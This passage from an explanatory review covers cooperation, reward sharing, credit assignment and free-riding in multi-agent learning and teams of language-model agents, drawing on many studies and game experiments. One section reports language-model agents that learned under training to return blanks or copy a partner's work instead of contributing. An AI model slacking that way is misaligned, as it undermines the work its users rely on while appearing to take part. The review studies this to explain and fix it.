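The agents in Commons Harvest first trained alone, and then with more and more others. They left enough apples to grow back when in groups of two to four, but stripped the patches in groups of five to seven, which left everyone worse off. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, while the group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent bears less of that loss as the group grows.

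### How much do agents need to share?

A designer can reduce this kind of conflict by giving each agent part of what the others earn. If r_i is the reward that agent *i* earns, sharing replaces it with

r_i′ = (1 − s) r_i + s × (team average),

where s runs from 0, for purely separate rewards, to 1, for a single team reward. The cap exchange from the first section, a prisoner's dilemma, can show how large s has to be. Sharing changes nothing when both players make the same choice. If only one hands over a cap, that player earns 0 and the other 3, for an average of 1.5. The table gives one player's reward after sharing.

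| | The other hands over | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This player hands over | 2 | 1.5s |
| This player keeps | 3 − 1.5s | 1 |

If the other player hands over, doing the same is better when 2 is more than 3 − 1.5s, which means that s must be above 2/3. If the other player keeps, handing over is better when 1.5s is more than 1, which gives the same threshold. Above it, each player does better to hand over the cap whatever the other does. This doesn't require full sharing, since at s = 2/3 each player still keeps two thirds of their own reward and receives a third of the other's. More generally, if cooperating lowers a player's own reward by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the threshold is 2c/(b + c).

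A shared reward can completely remove the temptation to defect, but in the stag hunt it only reduces the problem of doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. Two hunters who catch a stag get 4 each, while a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 and one who waits alone for the stag gets nothing. If they share everything, so that s is 1, and one goes for hare while the other goes for the stag, each gets 1.5. This is less than the 3 each gets when both hunt hare, so hunting hare together is still an equilibrium. Sharing does make that equilibrium easier to leave, because a hunter now does better to go for the stag if the chance that the partner will do so is above 3/8, compared with 3/4 without sharing.

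OpenAI used the same formula in OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI called s "team spirit" and raised it during training, so that each of the five players learned mainly from its own rewards at first and from the team's later. Dota 2 pits two teams against each other, so sharing rewards within a team did not reduce the conflict between teams.

When agents have different owners, giving away reward may be a real loss, so it is useful to know how little they can share and still cooperate. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game's self-interest level as the largest proportion of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them. This level is two thirds for the cap exchange. The researchers found that it can depend heavily on who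 receives the transfers.

For example, suppose seven players form a circle and each can give up 1 unit of reward to bring the next player 2. If everyone divides the reward they give away equally among the other six, each player gets back only a sixth of what the next player gives away, and gains by helping only if everyone gives away more than three quarters of their reward. If each player instead gives it all to the one player who can help them, giving away a little over a third is enough, as it is with two players.

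In a more complex game, nobody can work out the threshold on paper, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated it through training. They started with agents that had separate rewards, then increased the sharing in steps until the group's total was about as high as any they measured. In one of the seven-player games, the group earned an average of 295 when each agent kept 33 percent of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29 percent. More sharing brought no further improvement. At 29 percent, each agent still counted its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's, whereas an equal split would have left it with 14 percent. The jump is large, but the estimated threshold could be somewhat off because it comes from five training runs at each level.

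### Small teams and large ones

A designer can also divide a population into teams whose members share rewards only with each other. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) did this with 30 agents that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Teammates split their rewards equally. Each agent could see its partner's team but not its partner's identity.

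If an agent had to choose without knowing its partner's team, it would benefit from cooperating only if the chance of meeting a teammate was at least 2c/(b + c). This threshold is the same as before because a given chance of meeting a partner who shares all rewards has the same effect as always sharing that fraction of rewards. The threshold was 67 percent when cooperating reduced an agent's own reward by 1 and gave its partner 2, and 33 percent when it gave the partner 5. With five teams of six, the chance of meeting a teammate was only 20 percent, so the agents had an incentive to defect in both cases.

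The agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates whether the benefit of cooperation was 2 or 5. When it was 2, they defected against everyone else, much like the people and simulated players who were generous only within their own group. When it was 5, they learned to cooperate with other teams too, and the population earned almost as much as a single team of 30. Reciprocity may explain this, because agents could recognise another agent's team but not the individual. One member's defection could therefore lead others to defect against all of its teammates, who shared the loss. If so, a reward shared within small groups can encourage cooperation between them, provided that the groups meet often and cooperation is productive enough.

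Radke and colleagues also tested six agents in a version of Clean Up. Agents with separate rewards hardly cleaned the river and earned little. A single team of six did much better, but two teams of three and three teams of two did better still. In the most common pattern, four members of the single team cleaned while two picked apples, whereas the smaller teams together had two cleaners and four pickers. Some conflict remained between the smaller teams. In the three-pair run they describe, one pair relied on the other two to clean the river.

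It is odd that removing all conflict lowers the total, since a single team could have copied whatever the smaller teams did. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, explain it by what the agents can learn from their rewards. Suppose a prize pays out only after someone has visited a switch somewhere else. An agent on its own gets nothing at the switch and may never learn to go there. If a teammate is waiting at the prize, the agent gets half the payout while it is still at the switch. But as the team grows, the average reward depends less on what any one member does, and an agent can hardly tell a useful action from a useless one. They prove that the information an agent gets from its reward about its own actions shrinks to zero as the team gets larger.

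In an experiment based on the switch and the prize, a single agent achieved 25.2 percent of the best possible reward and a pair achieved 66.5 percent. Larger teams fell further short of what was possible for their size. Teams of two or four did best in Clean Up, and teams of two to four did best in a game of gathering food and water. Each agent learned separately, using its own experience, and methods that train a team centrally can divide the credit better. The right team size also depends on the task, because the best teams were just large enough to fill the different roles.

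### What if the sharing stops?

Willis and colleagues only increased the sharing, and Radke and colleagues kept it fixed within each experiment, so neither group tested whether cooperation would last after the sharing ended. In theory, the answer depends on the game and on whether the agents are still learning. An agent whose training has ended will keep handing over its cap, because its policy no longer changes. An agent still learning, but from its own reward alone, will earn more by keeping the cap and should drift back to doing so. Cooperation is more likely to last between two agents that have learned to hunt stag together, since neither gains by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag.

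The closest evidence comes from Commons Harvest, where agents that had picked apples with restraint in groups of four kept learning in larger groups and began to strip the patches. Their incentive changed because the group grew, not because sharing ended.

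## Why do some agents free-ride when the team is rewarded as a whole?

An agent on a team with a shared reward may contribute little because the effort isn't worthwhile for it, or because it never learned how much its effort helps. These two causes can produce behavior that looks the same, but they call for different remedies.

### When a team divides what it produces

Suppose each member of a ten-person team can give up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3 units, which the team splits equally. If everyone works, each member gets 3 and ends up 2 ahead. But each member gets back only a tenth of what they produce, or 0.3, so they lose 0.7 by working. A member who idles while the other nine work gets 2.7 without giving anything up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if everyone reasons this way, the team produces nothing.

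An unequal split doesn't solve the problem, because a member needs at least a third of the output to be willing to work, and only three members can have a third each. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, connected the free-rider problem to the requirement that members divide exactly what they produce. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, presents a proof that no rule for dividing the output can avoid the problem. In the ten-member team, if output drops from 30 to 27, everyone knows that somebody idled, but not who. To deter idling, the rule therefore has to cut every member's pay by at least the 1 that idling saves. Those cuts would total at least 10, but the members must divide all of the remaining 27 among themselves, so their total pay can fall by only 3.

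With these numbers, a team of three could just manage it. Border's proof lets members choose any level of effort, and then even two members can't reach the level that is best for the team. At that level, the last bit of effort benefits the team only as much as it burdens the member who makes it. A member who slacks off slightly therefore gains about as much as the team loses, so the reward cuts needed to deter both members add up to about twice the team's loss.

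Holmstrom proposes that someone outside the team, such as an owner, withhold the reward when the team falls short. Suppose the owner pays each member 2 if the team produces 30, and nothing otherwise. A member who idles while the others work now loses 2 to save effort worth 1. The members could instead agree to destroy the output themselves if anyone idles, but once someone had idled, they would all prefer to share the 27 still produced. Holmstrom suggests that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate therefore have an advantage over partnerships.

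The remedy has weaknesses. A member who expects someone else to idle has no reason to work, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The owner keeps 10 when everyone works but 27 when one member idles, and might gain by bribing a member to idle. If luck also affects output, or the members don't know the exact target, they are again tempted to idle, as they were in the poker-chip experiments with an uncertain threshold. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy isn't generally enough when members dislike risk, but that their dislike of risk makes another solution possible. He calls it a "massacre" contract, because it punishes all but one member when output is low. The members still divide everything, but none can count on being spared.

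Designers of artificial agents can often avoid this problem because a reward in training is only a number. If each of the ten agents receives the full team score instead of a tenth of it, an effort that takes 1 point from an agent earns it 3. The problem returns when agents split real earnings between different owners, as in Holmstrom's model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested five language models in a game based on that model, and three of them switched to helping a partner at about the share of the team's reward where helping became worthwhile for them.

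### Idle for no reason

An agent that receives the full team score and faces no penalty for effort can't gain by shirking, but it may still end up doing nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. They give the example of a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become the better scorer. When the other shoots, the result is usually worse, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs. Sunehag and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a single program to control two agents. The program ended up using only one, because the other agent's experiments got in its partner's way.

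Agents that learn separately also can't tell which changes in the score they caused, a problem Radke and colleagues found in large teams. Suppose each of ten agents adds 3 to the score by working, and each still chooses at random whether to work or idle. An agent's own choice changes the score by 3, while its nine teammates' choices typically move it up or down by about 4.5. With 99 teammates, that figure is about 15. An agent can eventually learn what its work is worth by averaging over many attempts, but it needs more attempts as the team grows.

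A shirker in Holmstrom's team would keep shirking even if it understood the game perfectly. But with better information or more practice, the weaker footballer could learn to shoot, and it would then score more for its team and so for itself. Sunehag and colleagues also recommend giving all the agents the same network, so that they can all do whatever one of them learns. However, agents that need different roles must also receive a label identifying their role, and the network can then learn to work in one role and idle in the other.

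### Working out who contributed

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a team result. Suppose two agents are clearing a backlog. The fast agent adds 6 to the score when it works, and the slow agent adds 4. Early in training, the slow agent works in only a quarter of its attempts. If it sees only the team score, it may get 4 for working while its partner idles, and then 6 for idling while its partner works. From those scores it would learn to idle, even though its work adds 4 to the team score. The table shows what the slow agent receives under the plain team score and under two kinds of individual credit.

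| Fast agent | Slow agent | Team score | Difference reward | Score above counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Works | Idles | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Idles | Works | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Idles | Idles | 0 | 0 | −1 |

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. The fast agent's contribution cancels out, so the slow agent gets 10 − 6 = 4 when both work and 6 − 6 = 0 when it idles. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) uses a version that keeps the agent in the team and compares the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action.

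Working out what the score would have been takes the most computation because, as *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out, a designer with a simulator has to run it again for every agent. The method in that paper instead uses a critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the team's score from what all the agents do. To judge the slow agent, the method holds the fast agent's action fixed and averages the critic's predictions over everything the slow agent might have done, weighted by how often it does each. If the fast agent is working, this counterfactual baseline is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7. Working scores 3 above the baseline and idling scores 1 below it, so training makes the slow agent work more often. Errors in the critic's predictions lead to errors in the credit each agent gets.

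In value factorisation, the approach of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent keeps its own estimate of what each of its actions is worth. Training adjusts these estimates until their sum predicts the team score, without asking a "what if" question. After enough attempts with scores of 10, 6, 4 and 0, the estimates fit only if the fast agent's value for working is 6 higher than its value for idling, and the slow agent's is 4 higher. Each agent can then choose the action it rates highest, which *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes as an advantage of using a sum. In two-player mazes where the agents saw only their immediate surroundings, value factorisation worked much better than separate learning or a single central controller.

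A sum is a poor description of the team's reward, though, when one agent's effort helps only if the other works too. Suppose a repair scores 10 if both agents work on it, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If each agent works a quarter of the time, the average score is ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 6 = −2 when an agent works and ¼ × −6 = −1.5 when it idles. Agents will therefore favour idling, whether they use factorised estimates or learn separately. Exact credit doesn't help either, because an agent that works while its partner idles really does lower the team's score by 6. Although the agents have identical interests, they end up idling, like the hunters who settle for hare.

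### Plain learning on StarCraft

Separate learning did surprisingly well in the StarCraft battles from the last section, given these difficulties. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used PPO, a standard method, to train each agent using only the team reward and its own observations. On three hard maps, their agents won 80, 60 and 90 percent of battles. A version whose critic used information from the whole battlefield won 0, 9 and 80 percent. Separate learning also beat QMIX, a leading factorisation method, on all three maps.

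Schroeder de Witt and colleagues favour the explanation that PPO limits how far an agent's policy can move in one update, so no agent faces teammates that change abruptly. Without this limit, the method performed badly on all six maps where they tested it. The comparison with a central critic calls for some caution, because the critic's figures came from another team's paper. But a central critic also did worse on a selection of hard maps when Schroeder de Witt's team tried it in their own program.

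These results show that elaborate credit assignment isn't always necessary, but they don't show that free-riding goes away without any countermeasure. The agents shared a network, which discourages free-riding. The maps also seem to lack traps like the repair that goes wrong when only one agent attempts it, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that their method can fall into such traps elsewhere.

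### Making it risky to rely on a partner

Qu and colleagues study the case where effort does have a private cost. Each agent's payoff is the shared reward minus its own cost, and they measure free-riding as the gap between two agents' costs. In their simplest example, both agents get 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If only one works, it ends up with 0.6 and the other with 1. Neither would gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium.

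Strategic risk aversion, the idea behind their adversarial training, makes free-riding less attractive because the agent allows for a partner that behaves worse than usual. Suppose the partner works 90 percent of the time. An agent that idles gets 1 when the partner works and nothing when it doesn't, an average of 0.9, while an agent that works gets 0.6 either way. With a risk aversion of 5 in Qu and colleagues' formula, idling is worth only about 0.45, so the agent does better to work.

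Their theorem covers symmetric games with two players and finitely many actions. If both players' risk aversion τ is greater than C/δ², their costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium. C is a constant that depends on the game and on how randomly the players act. Halving δ therefore quadruples the risk aversion the theorem requires.

The theorem guarantees more equal effort, which isn't always good for the team. In the simple example, the pair earns 1.6 in total when one agent works and 1.2 when both do, so free-riding is efficient there, even if it is unfair.

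In other games, risk aversion does help the team. Qu and colleagues describe two robots that push an object towards a target, each penalized for its own effort. If the job needs a force of 30, self-interested robots with no risk aversion push with 10 each, well short of what is needed. Taking effort into account, the best force for the pair is 12 each, and a moderate amount of risk aversion produces exactly that. More risk aversion makes them push too hard.

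The experimental results were also mixed. In the onion kitchen, risk aversion ended the idleness and raised the score. In a game of tag in which two agents chase a third, it did slightly worse than standard training. But the standard agents had learned to rely on a particular partner, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers changed the partner or the runner, while the risk-averse agents' scores hardly changed. In maths debates with an untrained partner from another model family, language models with the new training also answered 2 to 14 percent more problems correctly than models with ordinary training. Qu and colleagues add that making agents act more randomly, which worked well in Hanabi, doesn't solve free-riding.

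### Lazy language models

Free-riding also occurs in teams of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among five recurring ways their rewards go wrong. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents that solve maths problems by taking turns. One plans and monitors, and the other is supposed to work through the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. Both contributed substantially before training, but as training went on, the second agent increasingly returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written.

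Zhang and colleagues traced part of the free-riding to the training formula, which divided by the number of turns in a conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both end in the right answer, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second, so training favours short conversations. Conversations with a lazy partner tended to be short. This part of the free-riding therefore came from an accidental reward for brevity, not from agents saving effort.

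The untrained pair solved 75.0 percent of a standard set of 500 problems, and the trained pair solved 74.4 percent. The difference is only three problems, so the training had essentially no effect. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies brought the figure to 75.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues then removed the division, which on its own reduced the laziness but didn't end it. They also gave each step credit for how much it influenced the next one, and rewarded the second agent for discarding its earlier work when a fresh start helped. With all three changes, the pair reached 78.4 percent. The improvement can't all be due to less laziness, because the training also taught the agent when to start again.

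The older methods of assigning credit need some adaptation for language. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that factorisation fits poorly, because the same message can help in one context and harm in another, and that naive counterfactual comparisons take too much computation for long texts. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes restarting a team from the same point in its transcript with a different message and letting the conversation run to the end. This measures the value of the message, whereas removing an agent measures the value of its presence. *COSAC* (2026) avoids the extra runs by fitting a sum of individual contributions to a batch of results, much as in the example of the fast and slow agents. Compared with rival methods, it reduced regret, roughly the reward lost while learning, by 17 percent on science questions and 61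 percent on Python coding.

### Can a team learn without individual credit?

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) gave agents no individual credit. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to run small organisations, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. The copies share files and a message board. For most tasks, the researchers compared 16 attempts. If an attempt earned more than the average, training made everything its agents had written more likely, and if it earned less, training made it all less likely. An idle copy in a successful organisation therefore gets the same reinforcement as the copies that did the work. The method depends on idleness being no more common in good attempts than in bad ones, so that the undeserved reinforcement averages out.

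Over 200 training steps, the organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The largest organisations beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. But effort was very unequal. In software projects, chief executives increasingly hired a lead engineer, who took about twice as many steps producing the actual work as other specialists did. This looks more like specialisation than free-riding, though a large gap in effort would count as free-riding under Qu and colleagues' definition if effort had a private cost.

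Much of the gain came from doing more computation. A single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight agents working separately, with a ninth run to pick the best answer, scored almost as well on average. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a single agent with the same computing budget for comparison. They also doubt that the method alone will scale to hundreds of agents, because long tasks, many agents and a wide mix of tasks make the common signal noisier.

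Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, tested more directly whether a shared reward matters. They gave each of four copies of a small language model a private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted the complete sorted list. Sending one's number therefore helps only the others. Every agent received the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes. A team that succeeds with 40 percent of its allowance gets 0.9, and one that uses all of it gets 0.75. A team that fails gets 0 however little it wrote, because charging for failure would reward a losing team for giving up early. The cost of writing falls equally on everyone, so no agent can gain by leaving the writing to others.

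These teams succeeded 93 percent of the time, and most settled on having each agent announce its number once. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, teams succeeded 13 percent of the time. Agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. Teams trained on examples of successful teamwork succeeded only 35 percent of the time.

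In a second task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, and individual rewards worked about as well as the shared one. Any agent could find the exit by itself, so exchanging reports benefited it even when it was rewarded individually. A shared reward seems to matter most when an agent would otherwise gain nothing from helping.

Jha and colleagues criticise Avalon-M1 for building in a chief executive and for not showing that its organisations beat separate agents with the same training budget. In their own search task, teams of six communicating agents beat six separately trained agents by about 7 percentage points, but the advantage for teams of four wasn't statistically reliable. Their evidence is cleaner but much narrower. It comes from two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition.

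Both projects reached a different conclusion from Zhang and colleagues about whether language-model teams need individual credit. Private costs and separate networks can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' lazy pair had no private costs and also shared one model. The bias towards short conversations explains some of it. The tasks may matter too, since a planner can solve a maths problem without its partner, but an agent in s3 can't guess another agent's number. The conflict with Qu and colleagues is easier to resolve, at least in the kitchen, because each cook there bore a private cost for its own steps.

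The Avalon-M1 model was trained to work for a shared reward, but it contributed unreliably when payoffs were separate. Zarov and colleagues had versions of it from different stages of training play a public-goods game. At step 50, players contributed on average about half of what they had. The average was 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and about half again at step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. In a stag hunt that needed six of eight players, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. The agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but it didn't become more selfish. It isn't clear that the shared reward caused these changes, because there was only one training run and no similar model was trained on individual rewards.

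## How do language-model agents behave when they face a common challenge?

Few language-model agents have trained together on a team reward. Most learn about a shared challenge from a prompt, which may not specify whose interests they should serve. In experiments they often contribute generously, but how much they give depends little on how serious the challenge is.

### Paying to prevent nothing

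Huynh and colleagues tested this with the collective-risk game, in which six players may lose whatever they didn't contribute if the group raises less than 120 units. They tested five models of the kind companies might use to run large numbers of agents. For each model, six copies played ten games together at each of 11 risk levels, from no chance of loss to certain loss.

When the risk is zero, missing the target has no consequence and contributions aren't returned, so anything a player contributes is wasted. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as they did at higher risks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but about 20 of its 40 units at every other level, whether the risk was 10 percent or 90 percent.

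A contribution shows that an agent is responding to a challenge only if the agent would have behaved differently without the challenge. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game. They gave 20 units each even at a risk of 10 percent, where an agent in a group that gives nothing can expect to end up with 36. Someone who saw only the games with a 90 percent risk would wrongly attribute the contributions to the danger. Human groups, by contrast, reached the target half the time at 90 percent and never at 10 percent.

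A very cautious player might give the same amount at every risk above zero, because a catastrophe would leave it with nothing, but caution can't explain giving when the risk is zero. The wording of the prompt might explain it. The prompt used the name "climate account" for the pool and included a statement that the group "must" reach the target and two hints at an equal split, but no description of what a player was trying to achieve. A model could reasonably have assumed that its task was to reach the target.

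Huynh and colleagues therefore tried a neutral wording, and most of the models still contributed when the risk was zero. They then added that only the final cash payoff to the player itself mattered to it. The table shows the average contribution per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
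| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once they had a stated goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing when there was no risk, so much of the waste at zero risk had come from the lack of a goal. Both still responded to a low risk as they did to a high one. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

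In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether giving 2 units every round and reaching the target paid more on average than giving nothing and missing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk rose, but they contributed the same amounts as before. These games used the original prompt, so the models may have known which plan paid more without treating payoff as the aim.

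Grok 4.20 wasted the most, because its groups always reached the target but then kept contributing. Its average expected payoff across all risk levels was 5.0 units, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose groups also always reached the target. The prompt listed each round's contributions but not the running total, so some of the excess may come from arithmetic errors.

### One missed payment

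Qwen3-235B failed for a different reason. Its copies typically gave 2 units each for nine rounds, which brought the pool to about 108, and then almost all gave nothing in the last round. They reached the target in only 2 percent of games, although repeating their previous move would have been enough every time. At a risk of 90 percent, a player in such a group who gives nothing in the last round keeps 22 units but can expect to end up with only 2.2. If everyone had given 2 again, each would have kept 20. Even players in a group that never gives anything end up with an average of 4.

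The model skipped the payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have followed the round number rather than the state of the pool. It may have misapplied the advice, common in writing about repeated games, to defect in the last round, but the experiment recorded only choices, not the reasons for them. The behavior also depended on the prompt, since without the hints about an equal split, the copies reached the target but gave far more than they needed to.

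This habit did a lot of harm in groups that mixed different models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target when playing with copies of itself, but when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six copies, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. If five players each give exactly 20, the group falls short when the sixth gives 18. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could make up for the same partner's shortfall because they gave more than they needed to, which had looked wasteful when each model played only with copies of itself.

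The models responded to their partners but hardly to the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units on average when grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20. Huynh and colleagues also grouped single agents with five scripted players who always gave the same amount. For the four models other than Grok 4.20, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, and the risk and its interaction with the partners' behaviour accounted for at most 5 percent. Risk would have accounted for half the variation if a player had always made the best response.

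Some of the responses to partners made little sense. When grouped with five players who never gave anything, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 10 units after the target was out of reach, while the other three models gave almost nothing from that point. An agent that doesn't yet know its partners may have reason to contribute early, but not once the outcome can no longer change.

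### Which agents would people copy?

If people copy whichever agents earn the most, a generous model might fall out of use. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed games. Each simulated agent compared itself with another chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other's model if the other had earned more.

Qwen3-235B had the greatest advantage in a population of six, where all the agents played at one table. If the risk is 90 percent and one Qwen3-235B agent makes a table of Gemini agents fail, it can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. It is therefore the one worth copying, even though it made the whole table fail. A larger population also has tables with only Gemini agents, who keep 20 units each, so copying Qwen3-235B is much less attractive. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk once the population had seven or eight agents.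 Weakening the pressure to copy or removing one of the models changed which models won, so the specific winners matter less than why population size changed the result.

Population size is different from group size, however. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies written by three models for games including a simpler version of the collective-risk game. In each round of that version, every player gained 2 if at least half the group contributed, and anyone who didn't contribute kept an extra 1. The researchers asked each model to describe some strategies that served the group and others that served the player, then to turn its descriptions into code. They then simulated 512 users who copied the combinations of model and attitude (group-serving or self-serving) that earned more.

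When the users' agents played in larger groups, the population moved towards selfish strategies and low total payoffs, probably because one player's contribution is far less likely to decide the outcome among 64 players than among four. In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, every table had six seats however large the population was, so each contribution remained important.

Selection between groups may have the opposite effect. *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper by Luis Celiktemel and others cited by Huynh and colleagues, found that prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved through competition between individuals, but stayed cooperative when groups competed. This fits the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, in which group competition could protect existing cooperation.

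### Free-riding and overuse

More capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public-goods game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven, each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the player who contributed it. Players also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

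Four ordinary language models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of them, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time, and its written explanations described free-riding as the way to maximise its own payoff.

But the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two sets of models also differ in their training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran one model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The highest level had only one run, and its contributions varied widely, so this isn't reliable evidence that reasoning helps, but it does count against a simple rule that more reasoning produces more free-riding. The prompts also didn't state a goal, so some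 of the difference between the two sets may come from the goal each model assumed. The experiments ran in early 2025, so the models are now old.

Agents that cooperate as equals may stop cooperating when one of them has more power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Each may take up to $30 a round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. Together they can therefore take $60 a round indefinitely, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In one variant, a "boss" with the same $30 limit takes its share last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also goes last and may take everything that is left. The table shows how many of five runs lasted the full 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models in the study.

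| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Greed alone is a poor explanation for the worst results, because a selfish king that planned ahead would have kept the pool going. GPT-4o-mini's king typically took nearly everything in the first round, and the four agents' combined total then averaged about 42 points. In the game between equals, each agent had earned about 258.

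### Rival teams

The experiments described so far gave the agents a shared danger or resource, but no opponent. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether a rival team would increase cooperation. They built on the finding by Efferson and colleagues that repeated interaction and group competition together sustain much more cooperation than either does alone.

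Six copies of a small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. When both cooperated, each got 3 points, and when both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The prompt called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid words that might suggest how to behave. The researchers ran three versions of the tournament, each five times per model. The first had no teams, and every agent played every other agent. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third also had two teams, but agents played teammates as well as opponents. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

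| Model | Repeated interaction, no teams | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, as the theory predicts. But the prompts also gave the agents a different goal in each version. The goal was the highest personal score in the version without teams, the highest group score in the version with only competition, and both in the combined version.

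The team goal alone can remove the dilemma between teammates. Two teammates add 6 points to their team's score if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that wants a high team score should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if there is no rival team. Tonini and Galke found that the extra cooperation in the combined version came mainly from matches between teammates, which is what the instruction would produce. To isolate the effect of the rival, they would need a version with the same team goal and no rival.

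They emphasize the first move of each match, when the agents didn't yet know whom they were playing. Phi4 cooperated on 43 percent of first moves in the combined version and 29 percent in each of the others, and Qwen3 showed a similar but smaller difference. Competition could bring out a general friendliness in the agents. But two of an agent's five opponents in the combined version were teammates, compared with none in the competition-only version, so cooperating first could also be a reasonable bet on meeting a teammate.

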